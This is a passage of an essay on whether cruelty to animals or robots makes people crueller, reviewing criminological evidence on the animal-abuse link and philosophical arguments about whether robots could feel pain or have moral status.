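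## Whether cruelty to animals or robots spreads to people

Psychologists and criminologists have spent decades testing the claim that Judge Arnold made without evidence. They have good evidence that people who are cruel to animals are more likely than others to be violent towards people. They have much less evidence that the cruelty makes them violent, which is what the character argument needs. Researchers and campaigners often call the connection "the Link", a name that covers three claims:

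1. *Warning sign:* People who are cruel to animals are more likely than other people to be violent towards humans.
2. *Order:* The cruelty to animals comes before the violence.
3. *Cause:* Being cruel to animals makes people more violent than they would otherwise have been.

To show that cruelty to animals is a warning sign of violence towards people, a researcher has to compare cruel people with similar people who are not cruel. The reason for any difference in violence doesn't matter, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that the rash causes the fever. To show which behaviour comes first, the researcher needs dates for both, preferably from following the same people for years. Showing that cruelty causes violence is the hardest, because something else, such as a violent father, might produce both. The best test would be to change how people treat animals and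 see whether their violence towards people changes too.

A social worker who hears that a boy has drowned a cat can justify visiting his family even if cruelty to animals is only a warning sign of cruelty to people and not a cause of it. But a law against kicking robot dogs would protect people only if the kicking made someone crueler to people, because banning a symptom of cruelty would leave its cause in place.

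### Cruelty as a warning sign

The best-known comparison comes from Massachusetts, where in 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 animal abusers with those of 153 of their neighbours. *Recurrent Childhood Animal Cruelty* reports that the abusers were more likely to have been violent towards people, but also more likely to have committed property, drug and public disorder offences. According to a 1997 report on this research, the abusers were five times as likely to have committed violent crimes, four times as likely to have committed property crimes and three times as likely to have a record for drugs or disorderly conduct.

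Official records include only people who were reported, and neighbours may be quicker to report a man they already fear. Surveys avoid this problem. Lucia and Killias, in *Is Animal Cruelty a Marker of Interpersonal Violence and Delinquency?*, used a national survey of more than 3,600 Swiss pupils, 12 per cent of whom said they had been cruel to an animal. Cruelty was more closely linked to vandalism, violence and serious property offences than to shoplifting. In a survey of 41,931 American adults by Vaughn and colleagues, cruelty was most strongly associated with robbing or mugging people.

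Most of the research has used prisoners. Faunalytics' *Childhood Animal Cruelty Is “Red Flag” For Violent Offenders* describes a study of 100 men in a maximum-security prison, in which the violent offenders were more likely than the others to have committed extreme abuse against an animal as children. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera, in *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence*, reviewed 32 studies published between 1995 and July 2017. Of these, 18 used prison inmates. They concluded that childhood cruelty tends to occur alongside bullying and delinquency, and that repeated cruelty predicts violence in adulthood.

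The prison evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests, because several papers used the same men. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera point out that six of the papers they reviewed drew on one group of 180 inmates, and four more drew on another group of 261.

Earlier results were mixed. In 1987 Alan Felthous and Stephen Kellert reviewed 15 studies of childhood cruelty and later violence, of which five found a connection and ten did not. In *Childhood Cruelty to Animals and Later Aggression Against People*, Felthous and Kellert (1998) attributed such disagreements partly to method. The studies that found a connection tended to use direct interviews and to measure repeated violence rather than single acts. This explanation is reasonable, since one fight is weak evidence about a person, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

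Even a real association can be a poor guide to individuals. Animal abuse is fairly common among men, and most violent offenders do not report any. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera cite the sociologist Clifton Flynn's observation that most children who abuse animals never become violent towards people, and they warn that authorities who forget this may stigmatise children. The Swiss figure supports this, since 12 per cent of a generation is unlikely to become violent criminals. Stories about murderers are a particularly poor guide. More than half of a group of 36 convicted sexual murderers had abused animals when they were young, but this does not show how many boys who abuse animals become murderers.

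### Whether the cruelty comes first

Arluke and colleagues also checked the order of the offences in the records. The animal abuse was no more likely to come before the violence than after it. This is evidence against the common picture of a boy who starts with cats and moves on to people, as Tom Nero does in Hogarth's prints. It is not conclusive, because the records show only when people were caught, which may be long after they began. A boy who tortured a cat at nine would probably not have a record for it.

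*Recurrent Childhood Animal Cruelty* lists several studies that found cruelty to animals came before violence toward people. Some of these studies asked prisoners or defendants about their childhoods, which weakens their evidence. A study that asks about cruelty in childhood and violence in adulthood cannot find that the violence came first. Participants also had to remember events from decades earlier, and some may have exaggerated or hidden what they did.

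The better studies follow children as they grow up, but there are few of them. Of the 32 studies in the review by Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera, 27 observed people only once or asked them about their past. One exception, by Becker and colleagues, followed 363 children, some of whose mothers had stayed in shelters for battered women. Cruelty to animals predicted later delinquency even after the researchers allowed for family income and the mother's education, and the cruelty came before the offending more often than after.

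Pacific Standard's *Does Being Cruel to Animals as a Kid Predict Later Criminal Behavior?* describes a survey of two generations in which about 3 per cent of the parents said they had abused animals as children. These parents were more likely to commit domestic violence as adults, but also more likely to be victims of it. Parents who had been violent were also more likely to have children who, 14 years later, said they had been cruel to animals. So in these families, violence towards people also came before cruelty to animals.

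Even campaigners against animal abuse no longer insist that it comes before violence against people. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) says that abusers do not always "graduate" from animals to people, and that most research suggests animal cruelty is one of several antisocial behaviours a person may engage in at the same time or over a lifetime. The organisation wants courts and police to take animal cruelty seriously, so it had no obvious reason to concede this except the evidence.

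### Whether the cruelty causes the violence

Criminologists have two main explanations for the association. The *graduation hypothesis* is that cruelty to animals leads directly to violence against people, as Kant and Locke thought. The *deviance generalization hypothesis* is that people who break one rule tend to break others, either because one kind of misconduct leads to another or because different kinds have the same causes.

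These hypotheses predict different things about non-violent crime. If cruelty hardens people to suffering, it should predict assault better than burglary. Glenn Walters, a criminologist, tested this in 2013 with two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. In the first, covering 14 studies, violent prisoners and patients were more likely than non-violent ones to have a history of animal cruelty, though the two groups also differed in other ways. In the second, which used a handful of other studies, cruelty correlated as strongly with non-violent offending as with violent offending. Walters concluded that the association with violence is modest and, at least among males, not specific to violence. The Massachusetts figures are consistent with this, since the abusers exceeded their neighbours in property crime almost as much as in violent crime.

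Walters (2024), in *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship*, still treats the question as open and adds a third explanation, an "antecedent lifestyle", to the other two. His own studies show how an underlying cause could work. He and a colleague found no link between animal cruelty and later violence among young people whom courts had judged delinquent, or among male sex offenders. Cruelty was instead linked to family circumstances and to a fearless, uninhibited temperament. A boy with that temperament may hurt both animals and classmates, and he might hurt classmates just as often if he had never hurt an animal.

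Abuse at home could also explain some of the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people. The Environmental Risk Longitudinal Twin Study followed 2,232 British children and asked their mothers about cruelty to animals when the children were 5, 7, 10 and 12. About 9 per cent were cruel at some point. These children had higher odds of having been maltreated than the other children (an odds ratio of 3.32), although 56 per cent had not been maltreated. Maltreatment therefore cannot fully explain the cruelty, but researchers who ignored it could easily mistake its effects for the effects of hurting animals.

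In domestic violence, cruelty to animals and cruelty to people can also go together without one hardening people for the other. *Animal-Inclusive Protection Order Statutes* reports that in early studies, mostly of single American shelters, between 25 and 86 per cent of women said their abuser had also harmed or threatened their pets. A later study of 17 Canadian shelters found 89 per cent. The early studies had no comparison with women in non-abusive relationships. *Adult-perpetrated Animal Abuse*, a systematic review, found that abusive men use animals to control and frighten their partners, and that the partner's attachment to the pet affects this. Such a man hurts the dog because his partner loves it, not because he learned violence by practising on it. He could smash a robot dog for the same reason, and she would need protection from him whether or not smashing it changed his character.

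The best evidence for a causal effect comes from *Animal cruelty and bullying*, which used three rounds of data from the Pathways to Desistance project, a study of serious young offenders. The sample was 1,170 young men and boys with an average age of 16. The paper tested whether cruelty was followed by more delinquency. It found no indirect effect through impulsiveness, but it did find one through *moral disengagement*, which means talking oneself out of guilt, for example by blaming the victim or playing down the harm. This is close to what Locke feared. However, bullying people had the same effect, and the result depends on the researchers having measured everything else that might make a boy both cruel and delinquent. It may also not apply to boys who have never been in serious trouble.

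If the result is right, the argument is harder to extend to robots. A boy who torments a cat has a reason to feel guilty, and may deal with the guilt by telling himself that the cat doesn't matter. A man who kicks a robot dog, correctly believing that it feels nothing, has no such guilt to deal with. The effect could still occur if the robot's yelping made him feel guilty anyway and he got used to dismissing the feeling. But researchers would have to show that this happens with robots, since the evidence about boys and animals doesn't show it.

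Darling conceded to Kozlov that less empathic people are more likely to abuse animals, but that nobody knows whether the abuse makes them less empathic. This is a fair account of the research, and more cautious than her 2012 use of Kant. If low empathy comes first, kicking a robot dog every evening may not make a man more dangerous. In Darling's mallet experiment, participants who scored high on empathic concern hesitated longer before hitting the toy, which also fits the idea that empathy comes first.

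### Slaughterhouse workers

Johnson and Verdicchio offer a counterexample to the claim that cruelty to animals causes cruelty to people. They argue that farmers and abattoir workers do violence of a sort to animals for a living, and that many of them do not carry it over to people. Nozick asked whether butchers' work has this effect, a question Locke had thought he could answer.

Researchers can test whether slaughterhouse work makes violence more likely by comparing the rate of violence among slaughterhouse workers with the rate among similar people in other jobs. The work could raise that rate even though many slaughterhouse workers are gentle at home, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never develop it.

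There is some evidence linking slaughterhouse work to aggression and crime. Richards, Signal and Taylor (2013) compared farmers with meatworkers, and Coghlan and colleagues, who study social robots, cite the study as suggesting that slaughter workers are more aggressive towards people and have less empathy for animals. Amy Fitzgerald and two other sociologists reported in 2009 that, in 581 rural American counties between 1994 and 2002, slaughterhouse employment was associated with more arrests, including arrests for violent crimes and rape, than employment in other industries.

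Neither result shows that killing animals was the cause. People who are already less troubled by animals' pain may be more willing to take the job and stay in it. Slaughterhouse work is also dangerous, exhausting and badly paid, and a county's arrest rate doesn't show whether the people arrested worked on the killing floor. Coghlan and colleagues call the question live but unsettled, which seems right. The evidence on these workers therefore doesn't prove to either side's benefit that violence to animals spreads to people, as Darling's side holds, or that it doesn't, as Johnson and Verdicchio hold.

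The workers may also be a poor test of cruelty. Researchers usually define animal cruelty as socially unacceptable behaviour that intentionally causes useless suffering, which excludes normal farming and slaughter. The motive for hurting an animal seems to matter. In the sample of 261 inmates, the most common motives were anger, fun, dislike of the animal and imitation of others, but only fun predicted later convictions for violent crime. A man who kills pigs for wages resembles the engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance more than he resembles the man who kicks his robot dog for pleasure. If fun is the dangerous motive, the engineer's kicking gives little cause for concern. The finding is also compatible with Sparrow's view that enjoying cruelty reveals an existing vice.

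### What researchers know about robots

Experiments in which people hesitate to hurt a robot, or grow angry when someone else does, record immediate reactions, not how participants behave afterwards. Darling told Kozlov in 2021 that there was no good evidence that violence towards robots makes people violent, and in 2023 Flattery knew of no study linking the two.

There is evidence that some people want to hurt robots. *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* (The Conversation, 2019), in which Coghlan and colleagues summarise their research, mentions a study in which some children insulted, kicked and punched a service robot in a shopping mall when their parents were not there. The study doesn't show whether this behaviour spreads to people, because that would have required observing how the children treated other children before and after.

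In a 2019 philosophical paper, Coghlan and colleagues weighed the arguments on whether social robots, particularly robot animals, could make people kinder or crueller. They did no new experiment. They report that some experts think people subconsciously attribute feelings to robots, and that the way people treat robots can then influence how they treat living creatures. Coghlan and colleagues consider it possible but uncertain that people make this mistake. They add that people's treatment of robots could be linked to their character even if they don't make it. People pity characters in books without thinking they exist, and a robot that struggles, staggers, tries to flee and begs bystanders for help may arouse pity or cruelty more strongly than a character can.

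They conclude that there is some reason to think social robots may affect people's character, especially children's moral development and people's responses to animals. Both effects are plausible. Children's habits are still forming, as Locke said. A robot dog also resembles a dog more than a person, so if kicking it weakens anyone's restraint, dogs are likely to suffer first, and the law protects them less than it protects people. Most of the debate, following Kant, has looked for harm to humans and may have overlooked harm to animals.

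They do not treat their claim as established, though. They think that laws against cruelty to robots may be excessive in a liberal society, and recommend monitoring how robots influence people. The Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, already goes further and holds that new technologies should not encourage cruelty to robots that look and behave like people or animals.

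### What video games can and cannot show

Danaher and Darling both compare robots with violent video games, which have been studied much more. Like people who are cruel to robots, players act out violence against something that reacts but feels nothing, and they know that nobody is hurt. Coghlan and colleagues describe the evidence that violent films and games lead to violence towards others as inconclusive, and Darling agrees that there is no good evidence for it.

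Acting out violence does not inevitably make people violent, since a very large number of people play violent games without attacking anyone. This counts against any version of the argument in which knowing that a victim is unreal makes no difference. If years of shooting imaginary people had a large effect on players, researchers would probably have found it by now, which suggests that any effect of cruelty to robots would also be small.

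The dispute over violent video games cannot rule out that cruelty to robots spreads to people. The owner of a robot dog kicks a physical object in his home with his own foot instead of pressing a button. The robot may also respond to him as a pet does, over years, whereas a victim in a game usually appears for only a few seconds. These differences might make the habit carry over to people more easily, or kicking a robot might be so unlike anything its owner does to people that it carries over less. A game's rules and goal also give the player a reason to shoot, while a man who kicks his robot dog does so only because he wants to.

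So neither advocates nor opponents of robot protection can make their case just by citing the studies of violent games that support their side.

### Why good evidence will be hard to get

In his post on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher gives several reasons to doubt that researchers will settle the question soon. Research on violent media is highly contentious, and the effects it finds are often weak. Researchers and funders have agendas and stories they want to support. Violence also has many causes, which combine differently at different times, and he thinks it naive to expect any one of them, such as violence towards robots, to have an outsized influence.

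The last reason makes an effect hard to find, but not unimportant. A 1 per cent rise in violence would be very hard to detect in a study of a few hundred people, yet it would still matter in a country with millions of robots. However, a small effect is a weak basis for a law that restrains everyone, since being cruel to robots would not make most people more dangerous.

Johnson and Verdicchio add that even firm evidence that cruelty to humanoid robots makes people crueller to each other would not settle what to do. Lawmakers could restrict what people do to robots, or restrict their design so that robots look less human and show no signs of suffering. Animals can't be redesigned in this way, and their pain is real however they look. Danaher agrees that design could reduce the effect but doubts that it would be easy, because people attribute feelings to almost anything that seems to act on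 its own. He wants researchers to test proposals such as having robots remind users that robots feel nothing.

### A study that could decide it

No ethics committee would let researchers assign people at random to torture dogs, which is one reason the causal claim about animals has been so hard to test. Robots remove this obstacle, at least if they feel nothing. A researcher could divide adult volunteers at random into three groups and give each person a robot dog for several months:

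1. Members of one group regularly strike a robot that yelps and cowers.
2. Members of another group strike the same model just as often, but it takes the blows in silence.
3. Members of the remaining group play with the yelping model without striking it.

A difference between the two groups that strike the robot would show the effect of its apparent suffering, separate from any effect of hitting things. A difference between the two groups with yelping robots would show the effect of the blows. The study needs to last months because the character argument is about habits, and a single session with a mallet cannot form one.

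The researchers would test everyone's empathy before the robots arrived and again afterwards, which would address the gap that Darling described. They would also need to observe behaviour, such as how participants treat an irritating stranger played by an actor and how they handle a nervous dog under supervision. They could ask partners and colleagues for reports, and repeat everything a year later. The observers should not know which group a participant belonged to, and the researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting any data, so that nobody can choose the result that suits an agenda.

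Such a study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the expected difference in standard deviations. This gives roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If *d* is 0.1, a weak effect of the kind Danaher has in mind, each group needs about 1,600 people. With three groups, the study needs about 4,800, far more than took part in the mallet experiment.

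The results would still leave out children, the group Coghlan and colleagues worry about most, because training children to be cruel would be wrong if there were any real chance that it worked. Researchers could instead give some families a robot dog that withdraws when a child hits it and other families one that keeps wagging its tail, and compare how the children treat their friends and pets. This would also test Cappuccio and colleagues' fear that a robot that never objects will spoil its owner.

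The volunteers would also be kicking the robot because somebody asked them to, so the trial might miss an effect that occurs only in people who enjoy kicking it. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to recruit people and measure their empathy when they buy a robot, then follow them for years to see who starts kicking it and what happens to the people around them.

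## Why robots' lack of evolved sentience weakens the comparison

Until researchers run studies of that kind, the character argument gives only a weak reason to protect robots. Modern law protects dogs for their own sake, but Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that the comparison with animals does not justify protecting robots in the same way, because robots, unlike dogs, cannot suffer.

### Johnson and Verdicchio's argument

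They made the argument in a 2018 paper, *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals*. Danaher's post on Philosophical Disquisitions quotes the main passages and reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Animals can suffer.
2. Robots do not suffer and never will, and anyone who describes a robot as suffering is using a metaphor.
3. Animals have moral status because they can suffer.
4. So the comparison with animals does not support the claim that robots have moral status.

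The conclusion leaves open whether robots could have moral status for some other reason. If Kant was right that moral status depends on the capacity to act on reasons, a robot with that capacity would have moral status whether or not it could feel. Johnson and Verdicchio accept this, but point out that people who argue this way don't usually appeal to animals, since few people think animals act on moral reasons.

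Other philosophers, including Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, deny that moral status depends on suffering and argue that people's obligations to a robot depend on their relationship with it. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Could a robot feel pain?* that, on this view, a robot companion with a name and a place in somebody's home should have moral status. This would preserve the comparison with pets, but it seems to give a stray dog that nobody has met a weaker claim than a much-loved AIBO robot dog. Anyone who thinks kicking the stray is just as wrong will base that judgment on the dog's own characteristics rather than its relationships with people.

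Johnson and Verdicchio say that present robots feel nothing, which hardly anybody disputes. Even Danaher does not say that these robots have the moral status of animals. But Johnson and Verdicchio also make the much stronger claim that no future robot will suffer. They allow that engineers may build robots with states that people equate with suffering, but they find it unclear what this could mean except as a metaphor. Danaher rightly complains that they offer little reasoning beyond the assertion. If every description of a suffering robot counts as a metaphor, no discovery about a robot could prove them wrong.

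The philosopher David DeGrazia takes a more defensible position in *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022). He agrees that moral status depends on sentience, but he thinks nobody understands how minds relate to bodies well enough to rule out a sentient machine. A legislature deciding how to treat the robots now on sale needs only the claim that present robots aren't sentient. The stronger claim that no robot could ever be sentient matters to someone who wants to settle the question permanently.

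### How a dog's yelp differs from a robot's

People cannot feel a dog's pain, so they have to infer it. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, describes this reasoning as an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what one observes. A woman who burns her hand knows that it hurts and that the pain makes her cry out and pull away. When she sees a man hit a dog, and the dog screams, shrinks back and avoids him the next time, the best explanation is that the blow hurt the dog too.

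Evolution strengthens the inference that dogs feel pain. Dogs and people inherited similar nerves and brains from common ancestors, so an injury that hurts a person probably hurts a dog too. Pain also protects the body. People with congenital analgesia, a rare genetic disorder, cannot feel pain, and they injure themselves repeatedly because they don't rest or guard a damaged limb. Animals that felt pain would have avoided many such injuries, which helps explain why the capacity is so common.

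None of these reasons applies to a robot dog. DeGrazia points out that robots share no ancestry with people, have no nervous system to compare with ours and did not evolve by natural selection. Smids adds that the robot's yelp is better explained by its design, since engineers made it yelp when somebody hits it. He thinks nobody has any idea how to build a robot dog that feels pain, and that doing so would complicate the design without improving the robot's outward behaviour. So a manufacturer would have little reason to try.

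Designers add such displays to influence the people who see or hear them. The Furby, a talking toy, said "Me scared" when a child held it upside down. Shelley, a robot tortoise designed to teach children not to abuse robots, pulls its head and limbs into its shell when a child hits it. Simroid, a robot patient for dental students, yelps and grimaces if a student pokes it too hard. All these displays would work equally well if the robot felt nothing.

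Breeders have also shaped dogs over many generations, partly for their appeal, so a dog may whimper as it does partly because the sound moves people. But breeders started with animals that could already feel pain, whereas an engineer can make a robot whimper without including anything that causes the sound in a dog.

Smids mentions the philosopher Jeff Sebo's comparison of a lobster and a robot lobster that functions in the same way. A person might doubt that either feels anything and still think the living lobster is more likely to, because it shares ancestry and physiology with people.

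### Pain and reflexes

Even a living creature may react to injury without feeling pain. *Nociception* is the process by which a nervous system detects harm and triggers a reflex, such as pulling away. Pain, by contrast, is defined by the International Association for the Study of Pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is.

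Injury and pain can occur separately. Sharkey notes that soldiers wounded in battle may not notice their pain at first, while people who have lost a limb may feel pain where it used to be. Behaviour can also mislead. Cattle can suppress signs of pain to avoid attracting predators, so a quiet animal may be suffering.

Engineers have built robots with something like nociception. Kuehn and Haddadin gave a robot arm touch sensors and an "artificial robot nervous system" that turned collisions into signals of varying strength. The arm adapted its movements to the signal and moved away from the object when the signal was strongest. Feng and Zeng had a black object strike the arm of Nao, a small humanoid robot. The blow activated what they call a pain module, and the robot learned to associate the object with the blow. When its camera detected the object again, the robot moved to avoid it.

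In the Nao experiment, the robot learned from the blow, which is more than a simple reflex, but its makers can explain each step without supposing that it felt anything. Scientists could describe a dog's nerves in the same way, one signal at a time, and never find a feeling. But people have nerves too and know that signals in them can hurt, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about Nao's circuits.

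### The tests for pain in animals

Biologists who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for more than a reflex. Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon injected one group of trout with bee venom and another with vinegar, in an area where they had found sensitive nerves. A third group received harmless salt water, and the researchers only handled a fourth. The fish that received venom or vinegar behaved as though in distress and responded abnormally to changes in their tank. Morphine stopped the distress and restored their normal response.

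The effect of morphine suggests that something unpleasant was causing the behaviour and that the drug relieved it. Some researchers still disagree. Rose and colleagues argued in 2014 that reflexes can explain the results and that fish lack the brain structures needed for consciousness. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that birds also lack a neocortex, the outer brain layer in question, yet scientists accept that they feel pain.

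Sneddon and colleagues published a list of criteria for animal pain in 2014, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch added further indicators in 2017. Sharkey, who reports both lists, concludes that robots meet few of the criteria. Here is how a dog and a robot dog that yelps and cowers compare:

| Evidence of pain | Living dog | Robot dog |
|---|---|---|
| Signals of injury reach brain areas involved in learning and fear | Yes | It has no brain, only sensors and a program |
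| Injury changes breathing, heart rate or hormones | Yes | It has none of these |
| The animal guards, rubs or licks the wound, or limps | Yes | Only if designers program it to |
| Painkillers or local anaesthetics reduce these effects | Yes | A drug has nothing to act on |
| The animal learns to give itself a painkiller | Researchers could test this | A drug has nothing to relieve |
| The animal weighs avoiding harm against other things it wants | Yes, for instance when food lies beyond something painful | A program could imitate this |
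| The animal learns to avoid places where something hurt it | Yes | Possible, since Nao learned something similar |

The robot fails the tests for pain that depend on a living body, though a good engineer could make it pass most of the others. It would fail the drug tests even if it did suffer, because morphine acts on a particular kind of nervous system. These failures are therefore weak evidence that robots *cannot* feel pain, but they do mean that some of the best evidence for pain in dogs is missing for robots.

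The tests that a robot can pass can provide evidence of sentience in trout because no one designed trout to pass them. An engineer who knows the tests can program a robot to limp, avoid a room where it was kicked, and even stop yelping when its owner gives it a pretend painkiller. Researchers who saw the robot do these things would learn only that an engineer had programmed it to do them.

Shevlin's *How could we know when a robot was a moral patient?* (2021) proposes a test that does not require nerves. Under this test, an artificial system counts as a moral patient, a being that others can wrong, to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals that people already regard as moral patients. A robot that plays a recorded yelp when a sensor detects a blow would do badly, even if it sounded exactly like a dog, because it produces the sound in a different way.

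### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Danaher thinks that the search for hidden mechanisms mistakes the kind of evidence people have. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, defends a theory he calls *ethical behaviourism*, according to which a being that behaves like one with moral status should have the same status. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. People need evidence before they can say which beings have moral status.
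2. Whatever gives a being moral status, such as sentience, is something that nobody else can observe directly.
3. People therefore have to infer it from behaviour, and they already do so with other people and with animals.
4. So if a robot consistently behaves roughly as an animal does, in the respects that convince people that the animal has moral status, they should treat the robot in the same way or change their reasons for protecting the animal.
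5. Robots can behave in this way.
6. So robots can have significant moral status.

The theory concerns evidence of minds and leaves open what minds are. Danaher can agree that sentience is the ultimate reason not to kick a dog, while holding that behaviour such as yelping and recoiling is enough reason to believe the dog is sentient. He applies the same rule to the *philosophical zombie*, an imaginary being that looks and acts exactly like a person but has no experiences. Since nobody could tell a zombie from anyone else, he thinks people should treat it like anyone else.

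A single yelp is not enough to show that a robot is in pain. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into his office complaining about a sore leg. If he sees the friend running and jumping the next day, he has reason to think the friend was pretending. There would be similar reason to doubt a robot that yelped in front of its owner but behaved as though unhurt everywhere else. But if the robot's behaviour stayed consistent under testing, Danaher thinks people should not dismiss it as fake just because they suspect the robot feels nothing.

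He says he is defending a way of answering the question, not a verdict on today's robots, though he thinks robots may soon meet the necessary standard and some may already. If they do, people may have a duty not to damage them, erase their memories or switch them off without strong justification.

### Danaher's replies to critics

Danaher considers the objection that robots are made of the wrong material. He asks readers to imagine learning that their loving spouse of twenty years is a silicon-based alien. He thinks it would be cruel to decide that the spouse no longer mattered, and concludes that moral status does not require a particular biology.

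Another objection is that robots are manufactured. Danaher replies that people also design animals through selective breeding, and that a genetically engineered baby would matter as much as any other. He also doesn't think it matters that companies will build robots to serve their owners. The law already protects animals from their owners, and he thinks that if robots behave like beings with moral status, people should reconsider the system of ownership.

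These replies work against anyone who holds that only living, unmanufactured things can have moral status. Smids makes the subtler objection that a being's material and origin are evidence about whether it can feel, though he doesn't think they decide whether it matters. The robot dog's yelp is explained very well by its engineers' intent to simulate pain, while a real dog's yelp has no such explanation. Danaher's alien spouse does not answer this objection, because presumably no company designed the alien to imitate love, so a mind remains the best explanation of twenty years of affection.

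Smids also asks us to imagine a robot that runs on the same kind of processor as a robot dog, but finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit, and wags its tail like a dog. No animal behaves like this, so there is nothing to compare the robot with. But if the robot dog can feel, then surely this one can too. Behaviour therefore matters as evidence of the inner capacity to feel, and Smids sees no good reason to ignore other evidence about that capacity.

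Sharkey criticises Danaher's theory as vague because he does not make clear who should judge whether a robot's behaviour is close enough to an animal's, in how many situations, or over how long. She also accuses him of ignoring the science of animal pain, in which researchers study animals' nervous systems and responses to drugs as well as their behaviour.

That last charge isn't entirely fair, because Danaher counts brain activity, which scientists can observe, as behaviour. But this makes his theory harder to apply to robots. If brain activity counts, a robot dog differs greatly from a real dog in a way that scientists consider important. If it doesn't, Danaher has to explain why people should disregard it.

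He could answer that behaviour still comes first, because scientists learned which brain activity goes with pain only by asking people what they felt. They did learn it that way, but people also first judged heat by touch, and they now trust a thermometer over their fingers. Similarly, doctors can use what they have learned about nerves to suspect pain in a patient who can't move or speak.

Smids is right about the robot dog, then, because people know why it yelps. Danaher's theory is more persuasive against Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that no robot will ever suffer. If a robot began to show signs of pain that nobody had programmed and that it hadn't picked up by imitating animals or people, its design would no longer explain its behaviour. It would then be dogmatic to insist that any talk of its pain must be a metaphor. Smids doesn't rule out that somebody could build a robot that feels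 pain.

### Giving robots the benefit of the doubt

If people cannot be certain whether a being is sentient, they need a rule for what to do in the meantime. Sharkey describes three that Sebo considers:

- The *incautionary principle* lets people treat a doubtful being as if it felt nothing.
- The *precautionary principle* requires them to treat it as sentient.
- The *expected value principle* requires them to multiply their confidence that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were, and to give it that much weight.

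Sebo rejects the first rule on moral grounds. He concludes that a wide range of beings should have at least partial moral status, possibly including fetuses, plants and robots.

The history of how people have treated animals shows why precaution is appealing. Descartes' follower Malebranche believed that dogs cry without pain, and people who agreed with him risked doing terrible things to dogs. But the precautionary principle needs some limit, or a slight doubt about whether a toaster is sentient would be enough to protect it. Lobster sentience is in doubt because the evidence points both ways, while the doubt about a robot dog comes mostly from general ignorance about consciousness, which applies just as much to the toaster.

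Under the expected value principle, a slight chance that a robot is sentient gets little weight, but the results depend on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the chance that a robot dog is sentient is one in a thousand, and that a sentient one would matter as much as a real dog. Five million robot dogs would then count as much as 5,000 real ones. If the chance is one in a billion, the five million together would count for one two-hundredth of a real dog.

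Smids warns that caution can also do harm, because people might give robots time, money and care that they could have given to other people, or even risk their lives to save a machine. These risks are a reason to look for better evidence before granting protection. DeGrazia thinks people should develop tests for sentience now, so that they do not unknowingly wrong sentient robots.

He favours two tests proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider and her colleague Edwin Turner. In the *Chip Test*, surgeons would replace parts of a patient's brain with microchips, for example after removing a tumour, and ask whether the patient noticed any loss of experience. If not, the material in the chips could presumably support consciousness. In the *AI Consciousness Test*, testers would interview a machine about ideas such as reincarnation, which seem hard to grasp without having had experiences. They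 would restrict what the machine knew beforehand so that it could not repeat what people have written.

Neither test would help much with a robot pet. The Chip Test concerns a material inside a human brain, so it would not show that a toy containing the same material was conscious. A robot dog that could not talk would fail the interview, but this would not show that it lacked consciousness, because a real dog would fail too.

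### Surveys on whether AI systems could have feelings

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024. Sebo is one of the paper's authors. They asked about *subjective experience*, the ability to perceive or feel things from a point of view of one's own. This is slightly broader than sentience, because a being might have experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The median answers to some of their questions were:

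| | AI researchers | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI system had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that no AI system ever will | 10% | 25% |
| Confidence needed before granting any moral consideration | 65% | 67% |

Both groups therefore reject Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about the future, at least as a certainty. They would also want to be much more confident than they are about present systems before granting them moral consideration. But the medians hide wide disagreement. The researchers' average estimate for 2024 was about 12 per cent, so a minority must have given far higher figures than the rest. Publishing at AI conferences also doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness, so the figures are better evidence of opinion than of what will happen.

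Respondents were more likely to agree than disagree that the law should protect an AI system with subjective experience, and that people should care for it as they do for pets. But support for protecting such systems was much lower than for protecting animals, and closer to support for protecting businesses. So even if people came to believe that a robot could feel, they might not treat it as they treat a dog.

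AI companies also disagree about AI welfare. Dreksler and colleagues mention that Anthropic has begun to assess whether the welfare of its AI systems might matter, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

None of these results is about robots. Much of the recent debate concerns chatbots, and it began to draw wide attention in 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that a language model had developed subjective experience. If a manufacturer connected such a model to a robot dog, any uncertainty about whether the model is sentient would extend to the dog, but a recorded yelp would not be further evidence of sentience. The model might also run in a distant data centre, in which case it is hard to see why kicking the robot would hurt anything.

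### Needs, death and motives

Even if a robot could feel, its life might differ so much from an animal's that rules for animals would fit it badly. DeGrazia thinks people should look after the basic needs of sentient robots that live with them and depend on them as pets do, but it is not obvious what those needs would be. Animals need food, water, shelter, exercise and medical care because a living body has to keep repairing and regulating itself. A robot needs electricity and spare parts, but, as DeGrazia says, a car also needs oil, and a car does not care whether it gets any.

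Sharkey doubts that it makes sense to ask whether a robot's life is going well. Most animals are driven to move about and explore, and many need the company of their own kind, so shutting a dog in a dark cupboard would be cruel. A robot would not be deprived of anything there unless someone had programmed it to seek light or company. An ox also becomes exhausted after working all day, whereas a robot with an empty battery stops and can carry on as before once recharged.

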